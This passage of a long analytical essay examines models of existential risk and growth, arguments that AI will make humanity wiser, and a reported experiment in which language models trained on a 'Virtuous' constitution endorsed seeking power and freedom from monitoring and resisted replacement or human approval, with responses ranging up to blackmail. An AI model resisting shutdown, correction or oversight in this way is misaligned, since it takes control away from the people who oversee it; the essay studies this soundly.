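The model requires β to be larger than α. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while people go on consuming the same amount. The advance doubles the hazard, but x halves, which divides the hazard by four, so the hazard ends up at half its old level. Society can therefore always make itself safer by spending the proceeds of growth on protection. The model also requires β to be above 1, which means that each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before.

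Whether people will make these sacrifices depends on a third exponent, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. A 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one when γ is 1, and less to the rich person when γ is above 1.

In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In that case, as people get richer, another 1% of consumption becomes worth almost nothing to them, while the future they would lose in a catastrophe keeps a large value. They accept less and less risk for the sake of consumption, and the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area under its curve finite. At γ = 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the area grows without limit. Below 1, the hazard settles at a constant positive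 rate, and acceleration can shorten humanity's expected survival time by moving people out of a primitive but fairly safe condition sooner.

When γ is above 1, the hazard can rise and then fall. A society accepts dangerous technologies while it is poor and badly needs the income, then pays for safety as it grows richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. The model gives an economic reason to believe in the time of perils, without assuming a planner who has special concern for distant generations. Faster growth also helps because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now.

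Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2% a year, with the scale chosen so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. If technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the hazard in the year after the leap would be about 22% higher than it is now.

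If superhuman AI produced the ten-year leap in technology and did nothing else for safety, it would improve humanity's chances of survival only if its own chance of killing everyone were below 1.1%. To justify a 10% risk of extinction during the transition, it would have to do much more than advance technology by ten years.

The simulated society also sacrifices much of its potential consumption, but only after the hazard peaks. The authors call this delay potentially unappealing and say they could change it by adjusting the hazard function. After the peak, the formulas imply that within a century people would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume, though they would still consume about twice as much as when they started. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. The authors think this figure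 is far too low for their purposes because it leaves out income forgone through regulation and spending to guard against smaller disasters.

To avoid certain catastrophe, growth must also continue fast enough. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, then k would have to be above 5 under the simulation's values. Otherwise, wealth would accumulate too slowly to bring the hazard down in time.

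### Safety that improves on a fixed calendar

Both versions of the model assume that whatever makes people safe speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. Let the hazard be technology multiplied by a safety factor x, and let that factor improve with the passing of time alone:

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k.

The factor could represent laws and safety tools that take a certain number of years to develop, however fast laboratories work. Cumulative risk is the area under the hazard curve (1 + t)^(k−2), which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology accelerates to k = 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the area under the curve is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

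The same formula covers a world in which technology stands still. With k = 0, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%, the best result of the three. At k = 0.9, the chance of survival is about one in 22,000. Stagnation was fatal in the paper's main models because nothing else made the world safer, but here safety keeps improving even when technology does not advance.

Commentators who favour acceleration tend to leave out the paper's caveats. In *AI acceleration*, published in his newsletter Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis fairly summarises the main argument and then tells policymakers that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner proved their basic result only for a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may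 well do more good than changing the speed of all research. They also say that the paper is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### When the danger comes from the experiment itself

The danger considered so far has been state risk. For transition risk, suppose humanity will carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Running them in one year instead of ten wouldn't change that, but cancelling the last five would raise it to about 95%.

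Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard at each moment proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves how long it lasts, so the total hazard stays the same. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard for half as long, so the total doubles. That could happen if researchers who ran several experiments at once had less time to learn from each. If ζ is below 1, faster progress still lowers the total.

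Once society is already making sacrifices for safety through policy, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the β and γ from the simulation. This is because one sacrifice can protect against several experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases for a year covers two experiments if both happen that year. The authors acknowledge that this doesn't hold for protective equipment that each laboratory needs separately, and they describe their treatment of transition risk as "in no sense a thorough study".

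Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version, released in December 2025, reaches a more cautious main conclusion. They now look for the growth rate that gives the lowest total risk, and find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety. Passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, explain why such a limit can exist. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces the time spent in dangerous states. 2PM tells executives that risk "is outrun", a much stronger claim than the passages it quotes support.

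### Jones on growth and AI risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) treats AI as a transition risk. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all, if the society can stop using it at any time and be safe from then on. In his standard example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. He also assumes that a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption.

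When γ = 1 and today's consumption c is set at 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. Each additional year of AI adds 0.1 to this value. It also brings a 1% chance of extinction, an expected loss of 0.06 at first and more as life improves. The expected loss reaches 0.1, matching the gain, when ln c = 4, after 40 years. If humanity survives, people are then 55 times richer, but society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction over those 40 years.

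With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. It is still 6 today, but each rise in consumption adds less. In this case, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is a little over 4%. Even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so it could not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

The large difference comes entirely from how fast extra consumption loses value. As Thompson (2026) summarises in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, rapid growth is worth the risk only if γ is close to 1 or if AI greatly lengthens life. Longer life is an exception because extra years do not lose value the way extra goods do, which is also why Bostrom's patients accept such high risks.

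In both papers, a γ above 1 means that once people are rich enough, they would rather be safe than richer. Humanity needs that preference to survive a future of rapid growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, while in Jones's it leads people to stop AI early. The papers differ over what happens when progress stops. In Jones's example, the danger ends. If other technologies are already dangerous, stopping leaves people exposed to them, perhaps without the tools or wealth to reduce the risk.

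Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that Jones's model is essentially a special case of their own, with ζ = 1 and no safety policy. They agree that in this case total extinction risk depends only on the point at which society stops developing AI, not on how fast it gets there. Their paper does not imply that building a dangerous AI sooner makes the AI itself less dangerous.

### Which kind of danger is superhuman AI?

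Superhuman AI seems to carry both transition risk and state risk. Training a far more capable system might go wrong however long people wait before trying it. Once companies deploy a system, every month of use gives it another chance to act against its makers, and gives criminals another chance to misuse it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both in a model of AI development and adds something that improves as researchers work. The hazard per month is

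λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best AI system, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of operating a system at capability F, k(F) is the danger of each advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control, which may or may not end in extinction.

A pause can reduce the danger of every later system because researchers add to S month by month. If S never changed, slowing down could only do harm, since it would add months of operating risk without changing the risk of each advance.

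Gan models a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 40%, so the 40% is an assumption, not a finding. The calculation is still useful because it separates two effects of the pause. The first system is relatively safe, so operating it for an extra year adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk. What researchers learn in that year lowers the cumulative risk after the pause from 1.386 to 0.493.

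A pause near the end, by contrast, would be dangerous if the company kept its latest system running. At full speed, the last system has an operating hazard of about 0.6 a month, so running it for one more month would mean roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe. In the model, it is better to pause while systems are still weak, provided that researchers use the time well. In one of Gan's plans, a company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Catastrophe risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's central assumption, but the company would serve no customers for 30 months.

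Delay helps in this scenario because safety knowledge grows simply as time passes, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. That assumption could be wrong. If researchers can learn how to control powerful systems only by studying them, they would learn little during an early pause. Gan cites an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, which suggests that at least some of the knowledge depends on better AI. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

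The case for developing AI faster depends largely on whether safety research keeps up when companies accelerate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result would apply if AI sped up alignment research, biological defences and good regulation as much as it sped up AI itself. If laws and careful testing take a fixed number of years, their counterexample fits better.

### Thorstad's challenge to the time of perils

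The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Riley Harris has summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the view that reducing existential risk is far more important than any other cause. In the simplest model he considers, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than the century itself, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Reducing the risk has overwhelming value only if a short dangerous period leads to a long safe one in which life also keeps improving.

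Thorstad defines the time of perils as fewer than 50 centuries of high risk followed by a risk below 1% a century. This is looser than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for survival, because at a constant 1% a century humanity would last another 10,000 years on average but would be certain to die out eventually. He examines several arguments for the time of perils hypothesis and finds too little support for any of them. One is that people will settle other planets, but he thinks this would do little to protect humanity from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

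He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument, but he was responding to a 2020 draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth in that model raises the risk in each year but leads to fewer dangerous years, because society becomes rich enough to turn to safety sooner. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminished rapidly.

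Thorstad objected that the draft tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. He also thought it unclear whether more safety work would contain them, and he doubted that real societies would behave as well as the model's planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their new model is robust to his criticism.

They are at least partly right about the first objection. Technology now raises the hazard directly, through α, even if people consume the same share of what they could. The second objection still stands, because the authors assume that sacrifices can outpace the danger when they require β to be larger than α. They require this because catastrophe would otherwise be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. That is a reason to hope β is larger, but it isn't evidence that it is.

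The third objection seems to be the most serious, and the authors largely concede it. They write that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy is far from optimal even by ordinary economic standards. Thompson reports a 2025 estimate by Jones that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to prevent an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile, or around $300 billion a year for the United States.

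Wealth may also fail to lower the risk when countries or companies compete. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, wrote that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. The model cannot represent this because it has a single planner and no rivals. For example, a rich country might be willing to give up a lot of consumption for safety but still refuse to give up its lead in AI.

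One reader of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad connects the time of perils with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) only in a footnote. This reader thought such AI was the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Those people expect an aligned superhuman AI to remove the other dangers for good, as Binder assumes. Another reader replied that this idea is popular within a few subcultures but "severely unproven". Thorstad's paper does not refute the idea, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does not support it, since the hazard in their model falls because rich people pay for safety year after year.

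The remaining argument that Thorstad examines concerns wisdom more than wealth. Carl Sagan, Bostrom and Ord have each suggested that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger will pass once wisdom catches up. According to Harris, nobody had stated this argument precisely. Thorstad tried two ways of doing so and found neither convincing.

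## The argument that AI will force humanity to become wiser

Some people go further than Sagan, Bostrom and Ord and suggest that AI itself could make humanity's wisdom catch up, because living alongside such powerful machines will force people to mature. The most developed version of this argument comes from John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto who studies reasoning, mindfulness and the psychology of wisdom. He presented it in April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, in the video essay "AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take". He and the publisher Shawn Coyne then began turning the essay into a four-part book, *Mentoring the Machines*.

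About ten months later, Vervaeke summarised the essay in Climbing Mount Sophia's panel discussion *Wisdom in the Age of AI*. He declines to make predictions and thinks it ridiculous to forecast either utopia or extinction by extending one rising curve. He talks instead about thresholds, the points at which people will have to decide what kind of machine to build, such as whether to give AI systems bodies. People can choose badly at any threshold, so his argument does not predict that things will turn out well.

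### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Vervaeke argues that intelligence depends on ignoring things. A person crossing a street could attend to millions of details and remember millions of facts, but notices only the few that matter. In an Into the Impossible interview about the book *Mentoring the Machines*, he says this ability also makes people prone to deceive themselves, because they sometimes ignore what they need to know. For example, a manager who is sure a product works may stop noticing complaints about it.

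Rationality is the skill of catching and correcting this self-deception. Intelligence develops almost by itself in a child who is well fed, safe and surrounded by people who talk, but rationality takes deliberate effort. Vervaeke says that intelligence explains perhaps 30% of the variation in rationality between people, and even less of the variation in wisdom. The 30% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, so many intelligent people are not especially rational.

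He describes wise people as able to see through illusions and pick out what matters most in messy, unfamiliar situations. In short, he says, knowledge overcomes ignorance and wisdom overcomes foolishness (tim.blog, 2023). He also thinks wisdom requires caring about what is true, good and beautiful.

In the lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), Vervaeke argues that language models lack a body, the capacity to care, and "participatory knowing", which is the knowledge that comes from being a certain kind of creature or person. A single-celled paramecium moves towards food and away from poison because it has to keep itself alive, so information matters to it. Vervaeke thinks nothing matters to a language model in this way. It learns from human writing what people have found relevant, and inventing facts makes no difference to it. He calls the result a pantomime of intelligence. He concludes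 that a machine could become rational only if it were something like a living thing, with needs of its own.

The philosopher D. C. Schindler, who was on the same panel, doubts that engineers could ever build such a machine. He thinks that intelligence is a way of being, and that a machine that acts intelligently may still not be intelligent. Vervaeke replied that an aeroplane really flies, even though people built it and it works differently from a bird. This dispute matters much more for whether anyone could build a wise machine than for whether a machine could be dangerous, since a system could design a virus without caring about anything.

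### Raising machines instead of programming them

According to New Savanna's *an interesting video about implications* (2023), Vervaeke said in the video essay, "Don't try and code into them rules and values." The blogger disliked some of Vervaeke's vocabulary but thought his warning was worth hearing.

His reason is that rules written in advance work only as long as the machine does not change in ways its makers failed to foresee. A machine that could correct and improve itself might reorganise its own thinking until the rules no longer constrained it. Parents have the same problem. They cannot write a rule for every situation their children will meet, so they try to raise children who care about doing right. Vervaeke thinks this kind of mentoring is the only other method people have, though he admits that it is not guaranteed to work.

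He wants the machines to care about truth and goodness for their own sake, and would not try to make them serve human wishes. He hopes they would become humble when they discover how little of reality even they understand. They might then reach something like enlightenment and help people do the same. If the machines could not reach it, people would learn what is special about human beings and could get better at cultivating it. Enlightened machines might also leave, but he thinks this is the least likely outcome because the sages of history stayed to help others.

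Vervaeke argues that humanity has to become wiser because people cannot teach AI wisdom they lack, just as parents cannot teach their children what they do not have. According to the description of his 2025 lecture, "if we want wise machines, we must first become wiser ourselves." Companies can copy intelligence from human writing because intelligent people are everywhere, but wise people are rare, and Vervaeke doubts that many of those building AI are among them. People would have to become good examples and fill the internet with much wiser material.

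Vervaeke also suggests that companies might want wise machines because, as AI systems become more powerful, their mistakes will cost investors millions of dollars. Companies will then look for systems that can correct themselves and discover that they lack the wisdom to build them. He calls this a roadblock and says it gives him hope, but he also suspects that companies might ignore it and keep building pantomimes of intelligence. He says that people inside the companies are promoting his approach, and puts their chance of making a difference well below 70% but significantly above zero.

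Vervaeke's roadblock would stop a company that lacks wisdom from building a wise machine, but not from building a powerful one, and he says companies are already building powerful machines without wisdom. AI therefore puts pressure on people to become wiser only if they have already decided that they want it to be wise.

### AI as a test of maturity

Other writers argue only that AI will test how mature humanity is. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". He finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough to handle so much power. He thinks the odds are good, but only if people act decisively and carefully.

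Tristan Harris, a former technology designer who campaigns against harmful uses of technology, made a similar case at the TED conference in April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) argues that people failed to face the harms of social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. InspiringApps' *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference* quotes him calling AI "humanity's ultimate test and greatest invitation" to reach technological maturity. He wants laws that make companies liable for harm and protect whistleblowers. Fixable's *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation* says his central point is that the present way of deploying AI is a choice, which would mean that people can also decline the invitation.

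Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter that humanity seems to be approaching a point where its wisdom must grow as much as its power to affect the world, or it will face the consequences.

None of these people claims that humanity will become wiser. Sharma says it must, Harris says it can, and Amodei says humanity will probably survive if it acts well. Vervaeke comes closest to that claim because he describes how the pressure to become wiser might arise, but he offers this as a reason for hope.

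### The argument in five premises

To conclude that AI will make humanity wise enough to survive, someone would need to defend all of these premises:

1. Humanity will survive superhuman AI only if it becomes much wiser.
2. People will feel the need for more wisdom before it is too late.
3. People who feel this need will become wiser.
4. They will become wiser as fast as AI becomes more powerful.
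5. Wiser people will make wise machines, and wise machines will be safe.

"Must" turns into "will" when someone accepts premise 1 and skips the next three. Let S stand for humanity's survival and W for a large enough growth in wisdom. Premise 1 says that S cannot happen without W, so

P(S) ≤ P(W).

The premise that humanity must become wise enough to survive superhuman AI gives no reason to think that it is likely to do so. If humanity has a 20% chance of becoming wise enough, its chance of survival is at most 20%. Similarly, people whose kidneys have failed need dialysis or a transplant to live, and many die because they get neither.

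The mistake is easy to make because every surviving civilisation would have passed the test. Amodei opens his essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Only aliens who had survived it could answer. Their answer might be useful, but we could not learn from it how many other civilisations had died.

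The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 to 5. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%.

### Does survival require more wisdom?

Humanity might survive without becoming much wiser. Amodei acknowledges that AI may progress more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the dangers may never appear. Narrow rules might also be enough. Harris points out that countries have restrained nuclear testing and some kinds of genetic engineering. Doing so probably took enough good judgement to deal with each problem, but not greater wisdom in general.

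Vervaeke thinks otherwise because people keep releasing powerful technologies before they understand them. His example is observers who watched early nuclear explosions without understanding the radiation. That shows the danger of ignorance, but a better understanding of physics would have protected them even if they had been no wiser. Humanity has also survived nuclear weapons so far with roughly the wisdom it had in 1945.

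The premise is much more plausible if weakened to the claim that greater wisdom would improve humanity's odds of survival. That claim justifies trying to become wiser, but it doesn't show that survival depends on doing so.

### Will people feel the need in time?

Vervaeke expects financial losses to act as a warning. This could work for mistakes that begin small and hurt the company responsible. It would fail if a misaligned system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, because people might not get a chance to learn from the first serious loss.

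Some harmful systems also make money. Jonathan Pageau, an artist and writer on religious symbolism who was on the panel with Vervaeke, pointed to social media companies, which earned more by keeping people angry and attentive. Those companies had no financial reason to think they lacked wisdom. When errors do cost money, a company might respond with more testing or better insurance, which would make it more careful about particular losses but not necessarily about the future of humanity.

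Public alarm does not reliably rise with the danger, either. Amodei writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He attributes part of this change to a backlash against sensational warnings. Yet he thinks humanity was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. If he is right, people felt less need for wisdom while the danger was growing, at least until the AI incidents later in 2026.

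Amodei's own policy shows how hard it is to decide when to act. He favours limited rules for now and would support much stronger action if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger. This avoids costly rules against threats that may not exist, but it works only if the evidence appears while people still have time to act on it.

### Does feeling the need make people wiser?

People often respond to a frightening problem by avoiding it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris said that people who hear about all the risks of AI tend to feel overwhelmed and shut down. In an earlier episode (2025), Vervaeke said that people can also misdirect their need to mature. They can meet it only by changing themselves, but advertising and ideology persuade them to try to meet it by having something, such as a new car.

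Vervaeke's work contains even stronger evidence against this premise. When he asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. When he asks where they go for knowledge, they hesitantly mention science or the university. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they go anxiously silent. He takes the anxiety as a sign that they know they need wisdom but don't know where to find it, and he calls this a wisdom famine.

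He attributes the famine to the decline of religion. In most cultures, religious traditions taught practices that helped people notice their self-deceptions, but many people can no longer accept the beliefs that went with those practices. Information alone cannot replace the practices, because the mind adapts to resist simple attempts at change. Smokers, for example, usually know they should stop. By the same reasoning, someone can understand that AI demands better judgement and go on behaving as before.

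Competition makes this harder. Pageau said that Elon Musk had called OpenAI's work one of the most dangerous things in the world and then built a rival system, Grok. He also suggested that Vervaeke had reversed cause and effect, and that people are rushing to build AI because their wisdom has already declined, just as the sorcerer's apprentice uses magic that the sorcerer would have left alone. Vervaeke agreed with this description, though he still hopes that damaging failures will change people's minds. Sharma, an insider, described the same difficulty in his letter, writing that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is for people to let their values govern what they do.

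Fear has sometimes improved institutions. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both governments had learned to manage one kind of danger better, but their combined arsenals kept growing until the 1980s, so the larger danger remained. A frightening AI incident seems more likely to lead to similarly limited improvements than to a general growth in wisdom.

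### Can wisdom keep up with AI?

Amodei thinks AI systems may be only one or two years away from building their successors without human help. Vervaeke's practices work slowly, through years of training and the example of other people, and the traditions that taught them took centuries to develop. Even the comparison with parents suggests that people would become wiser too slowly to keep pace with AI, since raising a child takes about two decades.

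Vervaeke and Coyne, in *NEW AI Book*, look for a solution in what they call the commons, the voluntary cooperation of neighbours and communities. They think neither governments nor markets can solve the problem. Communities may well be the best place to learn wisdom, but they have no obvious way to make a company wait until they have learned it. Harris and Amodei both want laws as well, which can change faster than a culture.

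If technology accelerates while wisdom grows at its own, independent pace, humanity could lose any chance of survival, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. However, wisdom does not need to grow as fast as AI if people first become wise enough to slow AI down. AI might also help people reason better and so become wiser faster.

AI could just as easily make humanity less wise. Schindler's greatest worry is that people will align themselves to the machines. He compares this to what happens when psychiatric drugs treat part of a disorder and people begin to redefine the mind in terms of what the drugs can treat. If AI systems design people's homes, write their music and plan their cities without caring about anything, people might gradually pick up the same heartless habits.

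Vervaeke has already seen one version of this premise fail. He had hoped that scientists would create general AI by understanding the mind more deeply, and that they would gain wisdom along with that understanding. He feared that engineers would instead "hack" their way there first. In Voices with Vervaeke's *Can AI Ever Be Truly Conscious*, he says that his fears came true.

### Do wise people make wise machines?

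Good parents sometimes raise cruel children, and developers may have even less influence over the character of the AI they build. A child shares its parents' biology and lives with them for years, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of strangers and then goes through further training whose results its makers cannot fully predict. If AI systems work by processes unlike human thought, a good example might teach them only to imitate goodness.

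Unwise people might also build wise machines. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues, treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are "metacognitive" strategies for guiding one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge or looking at a dispute from the other side. The paper argues that AI is especially weak at metacognition and that improving it would make AI safer.

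In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius that still needs some wisdom from its human parents. This resembles Vervaeke's view, but Johnson and his colleagues next plan to build computational models of human wisdom that engineers can use. Engineers would need to study wise people but not be wise themselves, much as someone can write a good chess program without being a grandmaster. If this works, humanity could have wise machines without becoming any wiser. Vervaeke would presumably object that machines with strategies but no care would only be imitating wisdom more convincingly.

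### An experiment with virtuous models

AI systems might not be safe even if people could make them wise or virtuous. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training language models to follow three different sets of principles. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises an answer against a written "constitution" and rewrites it, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers.

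The Virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics and modern work derived from it, instructed the model to pursue excellence with honesty, temperance and justice. It also encouraged autonomy, dignity and a sense of self-worth. The Subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", instructed the model to accept human goals and authority. A Generic constitution contained ordinary instructions to be helpful and harmless.

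The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a small model trained only to be helpful. They trained some versions on ordinary safety problems, such as a request for help with stealing a wallet. They trained others on questions about power and human control as well, in case the ordinary problems did not teach what was distinctive about each constitution. They also tried to convert models that already had Generic safety training to one of the other characters. They repeated the main tests on two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

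They measured two kinds of danger. For general safety, they used simulated workplace tasks and HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For what they called existential risk, they asked each model whether it would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, such as wanting power or freedom from human monitoring. They also tested behaviour. In 50 scenarios, another AI system played someone who pressed the model to give up control or computing power. In 240 others, the model read staff emails and learned of a plan that affected it, such as replacing it or requiring human approval for its actions.

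| Training | Existential-risk tests | General safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Most risky answers; resisted human control more than Subordinate models | As safe as Generic models on HarmBench, and safer than Subordinate models |
| Subordinate | Fewest risky answers; resisted least | Least safe of the three |
| Converting a Generic model to Virtuous | Riskier | About as safe as before, or safer |
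| Converting a Generic model to Subordinate | Less risky | Less safe |

More Generic training did not significantly change the existential-risk answers, so the effect of the Virtuous training did not come just from longer training. The practice questions about power did not remove the difference. The trade-off makes sense because a model that trusts its own judgement will refuse to help a criminal but may also refuse to let its owner shut it down, while a model that obeys people will accept the shutdown but is more likely to help the criminal.

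The title claims more than the experiment can show. Del Pinal and colleagues measured attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a far more capable system. They acknowledge that a virtuous superhuman AI might choose to let people flourish, but argue that people would no longer be the only ones deciding. In the email scenarios, the score for resisting a decision covers everything from asking people to reconsider to blackmail, so a higher score could mean that a model objected politely more often.

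The result also depends on what counts as virtue. The Virtuous constitution explicitly valued autonomy and self-worth, so it is not very surprising that models trained on it showed a stronger preference for independence. Vervaeke puts more weight on humility. A humble machine might accept human control because neither it nor anyone else could yet verify that its values were good. Del Pinal and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a machine without a strong sense of self, a drive to improve itself and a right to demand reasons would be close to the Subordinate model. But a person can accept an audit without becoming a slave, and training a model on a constitution based on humility could test whether a model can do the same.

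The experiment is still a serious problem for Vervaeke's proposal, because he asks people to consider what it would mean for machines to "flourish for themselves", which is very close to what the Virtuous constitution encouraged. Virtuous machines might lower extinction risk by making it harder for a terrorist to get help with a bioweapon, but they might also raise it by making it easier for a machine to escape human control. The study did not measure which effect would be larger.

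### Changing human nature

If AI does not make people wiser by itself, they might try other means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed one in a 2008 paper and developed it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care mainly about their relatives, their friends and the near future, and feel much less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. These habits were good enough when one person could kill only a few others, but they are dangerous when a small group can kill millions, because causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.

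Persson and Savulescu support moral education but doubt that it works fast enough. They therefore want scientists to research moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. This would support the premise that people become wiser when they feel the need to, since a treatment might work even if good intentions had failed.

The bioethicist John Harris objected that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that doing right has little value without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who is kind by nature is no less free than anyone else. A practical objection seems stronger. To prevent a catastrophe that a few people could cause, the treatment would have to reach almost everyone, including people who want to do harm and would refuse it. A compulsory programme would give enormous power to the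 officials designing it, who would start with the same moral faults as everyone else.

Nobody has a suitable treatment, either. Persson and Savulescu discussed the hormone oxytocin, which some experiments had linked to trust. But Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin made people favour their own ethnic group, which could make a conflict worse. Kindness is also different from wisdom, since a kind engineer could still kill everyone by misjudging whether a system is safe.

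### A ban and smarter people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would stop work on superhuman AI, put large collections of AI chips under supervision and restrict research that makes AI more capable. As a last resort, governments would destroy illegal data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares hope scientists would use the extra time to make people more intelligent, perhaps intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem and to recognise when they had not solved it.

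This plan deals directly with the problem that AI is advancing faster than wisdom, by stopping AI while people catch up. It also requires less of humanity at the start than Vervaeke does. Governments would need only enough good judgement to make this one decision and keep to it.

Keeping to the ban could be very hard. Better algorithms may let people train dangerous systems with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller operations. An attack on a data centre could also start a war. Amodei warns that extreme demands lead to a backlash. He also rejects the certainty behind the ban, arguing that a theory about the incentives of AI systems cannot prove that they will destroy humanity. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the ban may still do more good than harm, but the case for it is less simple than if the chance is close to 100%.

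The wait could also be long. If scientists improved intelligence by selecting embryos, the first people to benefit would need two or three decades to grow up and train. Treatments that raised adults' intelligence could shorten the delay. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 30 years carries about a 3% risk of extinction from other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that risk because they think extinction is far more likely without the ban. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for people now alive would also count the many who would die of old age before the ban ended.

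More intelligent people would not necessarily be wiser. Suppose Vervaeke's figure of 30%, which implies a correlation of about 0.55, is right and also applies to enhanced people. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, or about one person in 740, would then be only about 1.6 standard deviations above average in rationality, or about one in 20. That would be a real improvement, but much smaller than the gain in intelligence. The relationship also might not hold for enhanced people, because a correlation between natural differences does not show what an artificial increase would do.

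In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu objected more directly to this kind of enhancement. They warned against improving intelligence without also improving morality, because if more people are intelligent enough to design weapons, more people can kill millions. A ban on superhuman AI would not remove that danger, and some of the smarter people might use their abilities to build the banned AI.

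## Did the AI incidents of 2026 make companies and governments act more wisely?

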